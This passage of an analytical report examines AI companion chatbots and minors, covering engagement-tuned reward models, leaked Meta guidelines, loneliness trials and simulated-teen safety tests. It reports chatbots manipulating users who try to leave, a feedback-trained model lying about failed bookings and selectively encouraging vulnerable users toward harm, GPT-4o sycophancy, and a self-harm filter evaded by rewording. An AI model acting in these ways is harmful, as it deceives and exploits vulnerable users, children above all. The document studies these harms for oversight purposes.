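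None of the published accounts isolates the commercial effect of removing minors from chat. Jones gives a baseline of about 184 million website visits a month, from the analytics firm Similarweb, but a later fall in visits could have had many causes. Within about a year, the company introduced advertising, removed minors from chat, added in-app purchases and switched to cheaper models. Average monthly computing costs fell by $3 million between 2025 and 2026, and no more than a third of that could have come from losing two million average users. One could get a better answer from the company's records, for instance by comparing spending by declared 16- and 17-year-olds before and after the removal with spending by 18- and 19-year-olds over the same months.

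Without such a comparison, the removal does not prove that the company sacrificed profit for safety, or that teenagers had no commercial value to it. According to Bot Mutiny, the states pointed out in the bankruptcy court that the restriction is voluntary, that a purchaser could reverse it, and that it did not cover Stories, another feature of the app. Minors' accounts are not supposed to pass to the buyer, but the buyer could still want new ones if advertising made minors' time on the app profitable.

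### Meta's guidelines

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has different reasons to want people to talk to its chatbots. A chatbot doesn't need to pay for itself if it brings people back to an app where they see advertisements. Koebler similarly argues that Meta and Google can subsidise their AI products with advertising revenue, while Character.AI had to find the money elsewhere.

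In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a firm whose contractors helped train chatbots that people build with Meta's AI Studio. The contractors were working on chatbots that message users first to follow up on an earlier conversation. For example, a chatbot that had discussed films with a user might ask a few days later whether they had seen anything good. According to the guidelines, the purpose was to provide value for users and improve re-engagement and retention.

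Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages and described some limits. A chatbot would write first only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. Meta presented the feature as a way for people to keep exploring subjects that interested them.

The guidelines are very strong evidence of Meta's aim, because the people training the chatbot had a written statement that it was meant to bring users back. But the guidelines don't establish that the messages brought anyone back, which would require an experiment, or that users who returned were worse off. Meta's limits also offer little protection to the users who most need it. A lonely 14-year-old would easily send five messages in two weeks, and would be less likely than most people to ignore the follow-up.

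In August 2025, Reuters published a more damaging document, an internal Meta standard of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children but prohibited some kinds of sexual description of children under 13. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

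Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The passages may have been a mistake that senior executives would have rejected if they had read them closely. But several departments had approved the document, so this was hardly one employee's error. The document is strong evidence that people at Meta had considered romantic chats with children and had written down that such chats were acceptable. It is weak evidence about motive, because the passages that Reuters published did not explain why Meta had set the limits where it did, and a wish for longer conversations is only one possible reason.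 The passages also don't show how many children had such conversations, since a model's replies don't always follow its guidelines.

A reviewer who followed the document would have found a romantic exchange between a chatbot and a 14-year-old acceptable, so the company would have recorded no failure and had nothing to report. An incident reporting law that let each operator define a failure by its own policies would have missed these conversations.

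There is less detail about what Character.AI employees knew. The Information reported that some of them worried about how the product was affecting children before the Google deal of August 2024. Sewell Setzer's mother sued after that, so the company can't plausibly argue that nobody there had thought of the danger before her lawsuit. But general worry doesn't show that employees knew a particular child was in trouble, and leaks of this kind tend to come from the most concerned employees.

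### What failures cost the company

Even a company that cared only about profit would have reasons to protect children. Lawsuits are expensive, regulators can impose penalties, and parents may keep their children away from an app with a bad reputation. If these costs are high enough, neglecting safety reduces profit and is bad management.

Character.AI's history offers some support for this. When it announced its bankruptcy, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Before the filing, it had approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). Its banker said that litigation and regulatory trouble had put bidders off. The app later drew a bid of just over $32 million at auction. Three years earlier, investors had valued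 the app's owner at $1 billion.

In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitive and were damaging Disney's reputation. Disney also had a copyright to defend, so child safety was not its only concern. A year later, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026), Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 staff, but its bid did not include the app.

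Legal trouble was not the main reason the company failed, however. Computing and salaries together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, and revenue never rose much above $5.3 million. Even with no legal costs, the company would have lost at least $4 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler likewise reports that the company considered its legal costs a contributing factor but thought the business was unsustainable without them. That admission is more credible because a bankrupt company has some reason to blame outsiders for its failure. Because the settlements with the families are confidential, the public cannot work out how much of the loss came from the failures themselves.

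The timing also weakens the deterrent. An advertisement shown to a teenager brings in money within weeks, but the company agreed to settle the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother almost two years after his death. The founders had already returned to Google by the time she sued. Kentucky has since sued them personally, which could make the next founders more careful, but a penalty imposed on a bankrupt company falls largely on its creditors. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it had only 18 employees left, fewer than one for every million monthly users, which was too few to start reading flagged conversations.

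How well a penalty deters a company also depends on how likely the company is to be caught. If Kentucky learned of one wilful violation in a thousand, its maximum penalty of $2,000 would amount to an expected $2 per violation, much less than a month's subscription. If a reporting duty raised that to one in ten, the expected penalty would be $200, or 20 months of subscription fees.

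## Experiments on chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Renewals are worth so much to a subscription app that its maker has good reason to train the chatbot directly on whether users stay. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, did this and published the results in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes each step and reports tests of the method on people using the app. The language models used are long out of date, but a company could apply the same method to any newer one.

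### How engagement training works

Chai started from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

Chai then collected a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one, it recorded how many more messages the user sent and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

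A simple rule labeled each chatbot reply in these records, so nobody had to read the conversations. A reply counted as engaging and got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and got a 0 otherwise. With K set at 2, a conversation with 20 chatbot replies would produce 18 ones and two zeros.

Next, Chai trained a reward model, a second and much smaller network that predicts the label a reply will get:

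R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

At every turn, the chatbot now wrote four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one. This left the chatbot itself unchanged. A company can also use the scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring replies. Irvine and colleagues described their work as a first step towards that.

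Finally, Chai randomly assigned live users to a chatbot with or without the reward model and measured the length of their conversations, usually over a 12-hour period. It then tested the most promising versions on new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 users in each group.

In one of the short tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples made the average conversation 51 per cent longer. The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 70 per cent, but the largest in its detailed results is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The 30-day test compared three reward models with having none:

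| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have been on the app on day 30, the best version would have had about 130.

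The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. Long chats and return visits are evidently different targets, and a company can choose between them. An app that depends on subscriptions would do best with the combined model, which had the largest gain in retention. Even the model that predicted only requests for a different reply, and barely lengthened conversations, would suit such an app better than the one that lengthened them most. Chai also trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply four stars, but it had no detectable effect on conversation length. Users' behavior was therefore a much better guide to keeping them talking than their ratings.

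The labels don't record why a conversation ended. Suppose a chatbot gives a distressed 15-year-old the number of a crisis line, and she closes the app to call it. The referral gets a 0, while a sympathetic question that kept her typing would have got a 1. A reward model trained on enough such cases would rank referrals below sympathetic questions. Irvine and colleagues did not test for this, and an operator could prevent it with a separate safety system that overrides the scores. They also did not measure users' welfare, although Chai already had large random groups of users and could have surveyed both groups at little extra cost.

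### Replies to users who say goodbye

If engagement training makes chatbots prolong conversations, the effect should be easiest to see when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones.

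The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular companion apps. They judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.AI's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. The average for those five was 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

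GPT-4o played the user in this audit, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". The model exchanged four messages with each chatbot and then sent a stock goodbye. The audit is therefore good evidence of what the apps would send a new user in 2025, but provides little evidence of what they sent people who had used them for months.

The study by De Freitas and colleagues is also weak evidence about what caused the replies. It left open whether they came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. A model trained on many romance novels might produce a clingy character without anyone rewarding it for retaining users. Chai, the company that had published its engagement training, had the lowest rate of these replies among the five.

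The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

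| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

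The paper describes the increase in engagement as up to fourteenfold, but the baseline was low because hardly anybody stayed after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people an average of 82 seconds longer. They stayed out of curiosity, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. A further experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hint worked equally well after a five-minute conversation and a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on an established attachment.

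Among a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Chai's simplest labelling scheme, with K set at 1, would have labelled the manipulative reply as engaging in each of these cases. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore learn to favour replies that users are trying to get away from.

Retention would be a better measure for the company to follow, up to a point. Replies that pleaded with users or refused to let them go made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a company that tracked return visits might remove those replies. Hints that the chatbot had more to say did not have this drawback. They were the most effective of the five tactics, and neither complaints nor cancellations would give a company much reason to remove them.

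The main weakness of these experiments is that the participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. They had no reason of their own to leave and no history with the chatbot. The experiments also followed them for only minutes, so they don't show whether a manipulative farewell brings anyone back the next day.

### Training on users' approval

A company can also train a chatbot on users' approval, usually by asking them to give replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

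The model started with safety training and initially behaved well in most of the test settings. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they rated it lower when it admitted an error. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded support for what they already wanted to do.

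The researchers then made only a small minority of the simulated users susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when susceptible users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

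If a chatbot misbehaves with two users in 100, an average over all conversations will look fine, and a tester who seems confident and independent may never see the problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

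However, all the users were simulated. The researchers chose which users would reward bad advice and made those users' weaknesses fairly obvious in the text the model received. The experiment shows that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't measure how often that happens in commercial products.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and endorsing their anger and doubts, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In early May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

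The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users who tried it in small live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it shows that a live comparison can favour a model that its maker will withdraw within days. The company found out about the problem quickly because the change affected everybody and people complained in public. If the model had flattered only its most dependent users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, far fewer people would have complained, and the users affected might have been the least likely to do so.

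### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Companion apps are designed to be warm as well as agreeable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this warmth directly with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The model's behaviour ranged from cold and formal to joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in a relationship.

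The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings of the model, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

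Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more, which they treated as an early sign of dependence. About 23 per cent of participants fitted this pattern. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, roughly one more person fitted the pattern. The effect is modest and the measure is crude. "Wanting" meant sadness at the end of a conversation, which isn't the same as being unable to stop. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

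Moderately warm models were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while very warm ones put people off. A company that tested different levels of warmth on its users and kept whichever they preferred would therefore tend to end up near the level that produces the most attachment, even if it never aimed for that. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to this level.

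Using the warmer chatbot for a month had no detectable effect on emotional health, or on loneliness and social connection taken together. People felt slightly better right after talking to it, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. The experiment compared warm and cold chatbots, so it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

### Short-term relief and longer-term loneliness

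The best-known experimental result in favour of AI companions comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In the journal version, published in 2026, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. One of the group's datasets covers 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *CoMPASS* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots for unhealthy attachment, cites two further chatbot studies with similar results.

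This relief is very likely real. A lonely person usually feels better after a friendly conversation, and De Freitas and colleagues attributed the effect largely to feeling heard. But a week is too short to show whether someone who gets that feeling from an app will stop looking for it elsewhere.

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample was 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a report for Fortune. After 28 days, the people assigned to talk to an AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, and they ate more dinners alone, even though on average they rated the conversations as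 pleasant.

This result deserves more weight than any other here because the researchers preregistered their plans, the sample was very large, and the outcomes all pointed the same way. The harm may still be small. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik intended to recruit enough people to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of loneliness.

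The trial's main weakness is that its control group had no daily task. Describing their worries for 28 days may make people feel worse whether they use a chatbot or a notebook, and Fréget and colleagues named rumination as a possible mechanism. The researchers relied on participants to report how often they had talked to the AI, and never saw the conversations. Participants could choose any tool, so many presumably used a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

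A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) included a journal-writing group. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed as a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but with about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small increase or decrease in loneliness caused by the chatbot.

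*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Many habit-forming activities are harmless. However, the trial was too small to rule out an effect as slight as the one the French study could detect.

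Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the most widely discussed of the earlier trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two kinds of voice. Each person was assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from the trial. Emotional support accounted for 43 per cent of conversations among people assigned personal topics, and about 10 per cent among those who could talk about anything.

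An earlier version of the paper reported that voice had some benefits. In the revised version, neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could only compare kinds of chatbot use. With around 330 people assigned to each topic, the trial was probably also too small to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

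People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not assign anybody to heavy use, so although this finding is often treated as evidence of harm, lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found some support for both explanations. People who used social chatbots more went on to feel more isolated on a single-question measure, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Chatbot use didn't significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of connection.

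*Living with AI Companions* (2026) has the advantage of studying people who chose a companion app for themselves. Among Character.AI users, sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to explain the link. But the researchers surveyed people about their own use rather than assigning them a companion, so people who were already losing touch with friends may have been more likely to keep using the app.

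Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses to use chatbots by taking them away from existing users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Those participants also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

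Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Uneven dropout makes this result less certain. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. The researchers adjusted for the dropout, but no adjustment can recover the missing answers. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

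Very few participants used ChatGPT as a companion. For 84 per cent, the most frequent use was productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3 per cent of their conversation topics. An assistant can apparently reduce contact with other people just by being the easiest place to ask a question. If so, banning companion personas would not solve the whole problem, and some of the loneliness that people blame on engagement-driven design may come from chatbots simply being useful.

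The results of the short and long trials are largely compatible. Kirk and colleagues found both patterns in the same people, who felt better after a conversation but were no better off after a month. On present evidence, a companion chatbot can comfort an adult briefly, but the longer trials give no good reason to expect lasting relief from loneliness. The largest of them suggests that regular personal conversations make loneliness slightly worse.

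### What applies to minors

These trials recruited adults. The students in British Columbia, most of them presumably 18 or 19, were closest in age to the minors whom child-safety laws protect. Participants in the farewell experiments were in their forties on average. How much of this evidence applies to a 14-year-old depends on whether it describes how the chatbot behaves or how people respond to it.

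The findings about training apply almost unchanged to minors. Chai's labels depended only on what users did next, so the method would work the same way on messages from a child. Each reply counted as a separate example, so someone who exchanged 500 messages with the chatbot contributed 100 times as much training data as someone who exchanged five. If an app's heaviest users are teenagers, the reward model will mostly learn what keeps teenagers talking, even if they are a small minority of accounts.

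The audit of farewells also applies fairly well to minors, because it recorded what the apps sent. A 14-year-old who said goodbye to the same characters in 2025 would probably have received similar replies, unless the app gave minors a different model, as Character.AI said it did.

The effect on minors may differ in size from the effect on adults. De Freitas and colleagues suggested that teenagers could be more vulnerable. Teenagers may find it harder to ignore a character that hints at a secret, but they may also recognise the trick sooner than a 45-year-old would. Eighty-two seconds is trivial for an adult in a paid experiment, but a child who is supposed to be asleep might say goodbye five times in a night and start a new conversation each time. The adult figures don't show how often that happens.

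The findings on loneliness are even harder to apply to minors. Adults who gave up ChatGPT sometimes turned to colleagues instead. A pupil sees classmates all day whether or not she talks to a chatbot in the evening, so she may have less contact to lose. But a boy with no friends at school might lose his only practice at making them, or get comfort he could not have found elsewhere. The adult trials are a reason to doubt claims that companions cure loneliness in teenagers, but regulators can't use them to estimate how much harm to expect.

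An ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign lonely 13-year-olds to a chatbot that begs them to stay, but it might well approve an experiment that removes the chatbot or its pleas. Researchers could pay families to go two weeks without chatbots, as Zhao and colleagues paid adults to do. An operator with teenage users could have its chatbot give a random half of them a plain goodbye for a month, then compare how late the two groups stayed up talking and how they reported feeling. Chai was already running 30-day comparisons of this kind in 2023 to find which replies brought people back.

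## Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

In a simulated-teen test, an adult or another language model poses as a teenager, because researchers can't ethically test a chatbot on a distressed 14-year-old. The researchers open an account, send messages a teenager might send, and score the replies. Because they write the messages, they know when the chatbot should have given a crisis referral, which a company's annual totals would not show.

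### How a test works

Researchers first invent a persona with an age, interests, family troubles and a reason for talking to a chatbot. The age they register matters because many apps apply extra protections to users registered as minors. To find out what happens to children who lie about their age, researchers can register an adult's birth date and mention in the chat that they are 13.

A fixed list of prompts lets researchers send identical messages to two chatbots, or to one chatbot before and after an update. However, the scripted user can't react to replies, so if the chatbot asks whether the user is safe, the question goes unanswered. Human testers who improvise can respond to what the chatbot writes, but no two conversations will be alike, and the testers may steer the chatbot towards harmful replies. Some researchers have a language model play the teenager from a written profile,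 which makes it practical to run thousands of conversations in which the simulated teenager responds to the chatbot.

Scoring is most reliable when experts decide beforehand what a good reply must contain. Replies to the same prompt also vary, so one run proves little. A chatbot that omits a hotline from one reply in ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single run. Ten runs would expose the fault about 65 per cent of the time, and 22 runs about 90 per cent. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, often repeats prompts for this reason, according to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

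### Fifty characters on Character.AI

Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025, when it still let 13-year-olds chat freely. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) describes how adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They registered each account with the persona's age, except that they registered the 12-year-old as 13, the app's minimum age.

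For each child, the researchers picked ten characters that matched the child's interests and already had at least 5,000 interactions. The characters included Eeyore, an art teacher and imitations of celebrities. In the first five minutes of each opening conversation, the researcher mentioned the child's age, so the app had it from two sources. The researchers spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, then had longer conversations with the 26 that contributed ideas and asked questions.

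The testers logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of chat, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They classed 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to the user or others, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech.

Each harmful reply counted once, however long it was. The grooming category included simulated sexual acts, but also flirting, excessive praise, offers of gifts, claims that the relationship was special, suggestions to hide it from parents, and non-sexual touching such as cuddling. The 296 replies in this category were therefore not necessarily sexually explicit. The figure also doesn't measure the number of grooming patterns, because a single conversation could have produced dozens of these replies. ParentsTogether Action published its transcripts, so other researchers could count the patterns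 by reading whole conversations.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews, found that parents and experts were similarly divided when they read real conversations between young people and AI companions. Parents considered a single flirtatious message or mention of suicide high risk, while experts looked for repetition. The Character.AI test followed the parents' approach and counted single instances as harm.

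The rate of one harmful reply every four and a half minutes is higher than an ordinary child would meet, because the researchers had dropped the duller characters and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see what would happen. In other cases the characters made sexual advances unprompted, according to Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* (2025), which summarises a Washington Post report. Character.AI responded that it had removed the celebrity imitations and that the test accounts should have triggered its stricter protections for minors. If the researchers set up the accounts as they described, this response makes the result worse for the company, because the harmful messages reached accounts that should have had those protections.

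In one exchange, the 13-year-old persona began telling Eeyore that she hurt herself. The app blocked the message and displayed a helpline. She then reworded it using common slang for self-harm, and Eeyore replied, "that sounds nice".

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT applies to accounts known or suspected to belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts earlier that summer, and repeated the tests after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. In its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for minors, the worst of its five ratings, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

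The crisis test used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the prompts to ChatGPT from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded the contents of its replies to those 201.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
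| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, 26 per cent of the replies offered none of the three resources, so the institute found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a referral. ChatGPT missed 77 per cent if only a hotline counts, but at most 6 per cent if advice to speak to a trusted adult is enough. A hotline isn't the best answer to every one of the 201 prompts, since a girl who has been purging for a year, for example, needs a doctor more urgently. But telling a trusted adult may not help a teenager like one of the institute's personas, whose only parent is abusive.

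The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not be the cause. The institute acknowledges this, and also that it did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. Testers would rarely disagree about whether a reply named a hotline, so inconsistent scoring is more of a concern for the more subjective judgements about tone.

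The decline in hotline referrals varied greatly by condition.

| Subject of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

On suicide and self-harm, 88 per cent of replies included some kind of resource both before and after the launch. The institute expects a chatbot to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs detached from reality, as in psychosis and mania.

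ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts judged that none of the 30 warranted them. A teenager who gets a crisis message after asking about concentration may stop reading such messages. Earlier, Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions.

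OpenAI disputes that referrals declined. It told Axios that in its own, larger dataset, ChatGPT displayed hotline information to users under 18 more often during the period (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Both findings could be correct, because displays would also rise if more teenagers wrote about suicide after the summer, or if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to people who didn't need them. The institute used the same messages throughout its test, whereas OpenAI's count also depends on what users write.

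Clinical reviewers found much of the advice in the crisis replies sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and see a paediatrician. The replies were about half as long as before but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. Operators can evidently do much to prevent explicit roleplay with users who give their real age. ChatGPT was less reliable when testers only implied a romance, and it answered "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would. It also agreed to some violent scenes that OpenAI's rules for minors prohibit, in one case immediately after saying it wouldn't take part.

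### Invitations to keep talking

Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, and 28 per cent ended with one. Afterwards, 13 per cent contained a question and 2 per cent ended with one. Removing questions was an obvious way for OpenAI to stop prolonging conversations, if that was its aim, but many of the earlier questions were safety checks a clinician might make, such as asking whether a girl who had been purging felt faint. The counts don't separate these checks from questions meant to keep someone chatting.

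Other invitations to keep talking remained. Common Sense Media describes "engagement cues" as pervasive, even in crises. When a tester described increasingly psychotic beliefs, ChatGPT replied, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." Common Sense Media gives examples of such cues but no count, so this evidence is weaker than its figures on referrals. An offer to keep listening may comfort someone who is alone at night, but it becomes a problem when it replaces a referral.

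ChatGPT was much better at directing teenagers to an adult when the risk came from another person than when it came from their attachment to ChatGPT. When a user said that friends thought the user talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot acknowledged their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It wrote the same sentence before and after OpenAI launched the new mode, which the company had promised would not encourage emotional dependence.

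Two interruptions had a more obvious commercial purpose. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the user for an App Store rating. In another chat, where the persona had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, the app showed two replies and asked which she preferred. Her answer, if OpenAI trained on it, would have helped teach the model how to talk to people in psychosis.

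Break reminders were unlikely to shorten users' sessions because they rarely appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split among several chats, so a teenager who started a new chat for each subject might never see one.

OpenAI's published objections mainly concern the alerts and crisis referrals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the company released its own usage figures but did not answer when asked whether it uses conversation length to evaluate the teen mode.

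### Parental alerts

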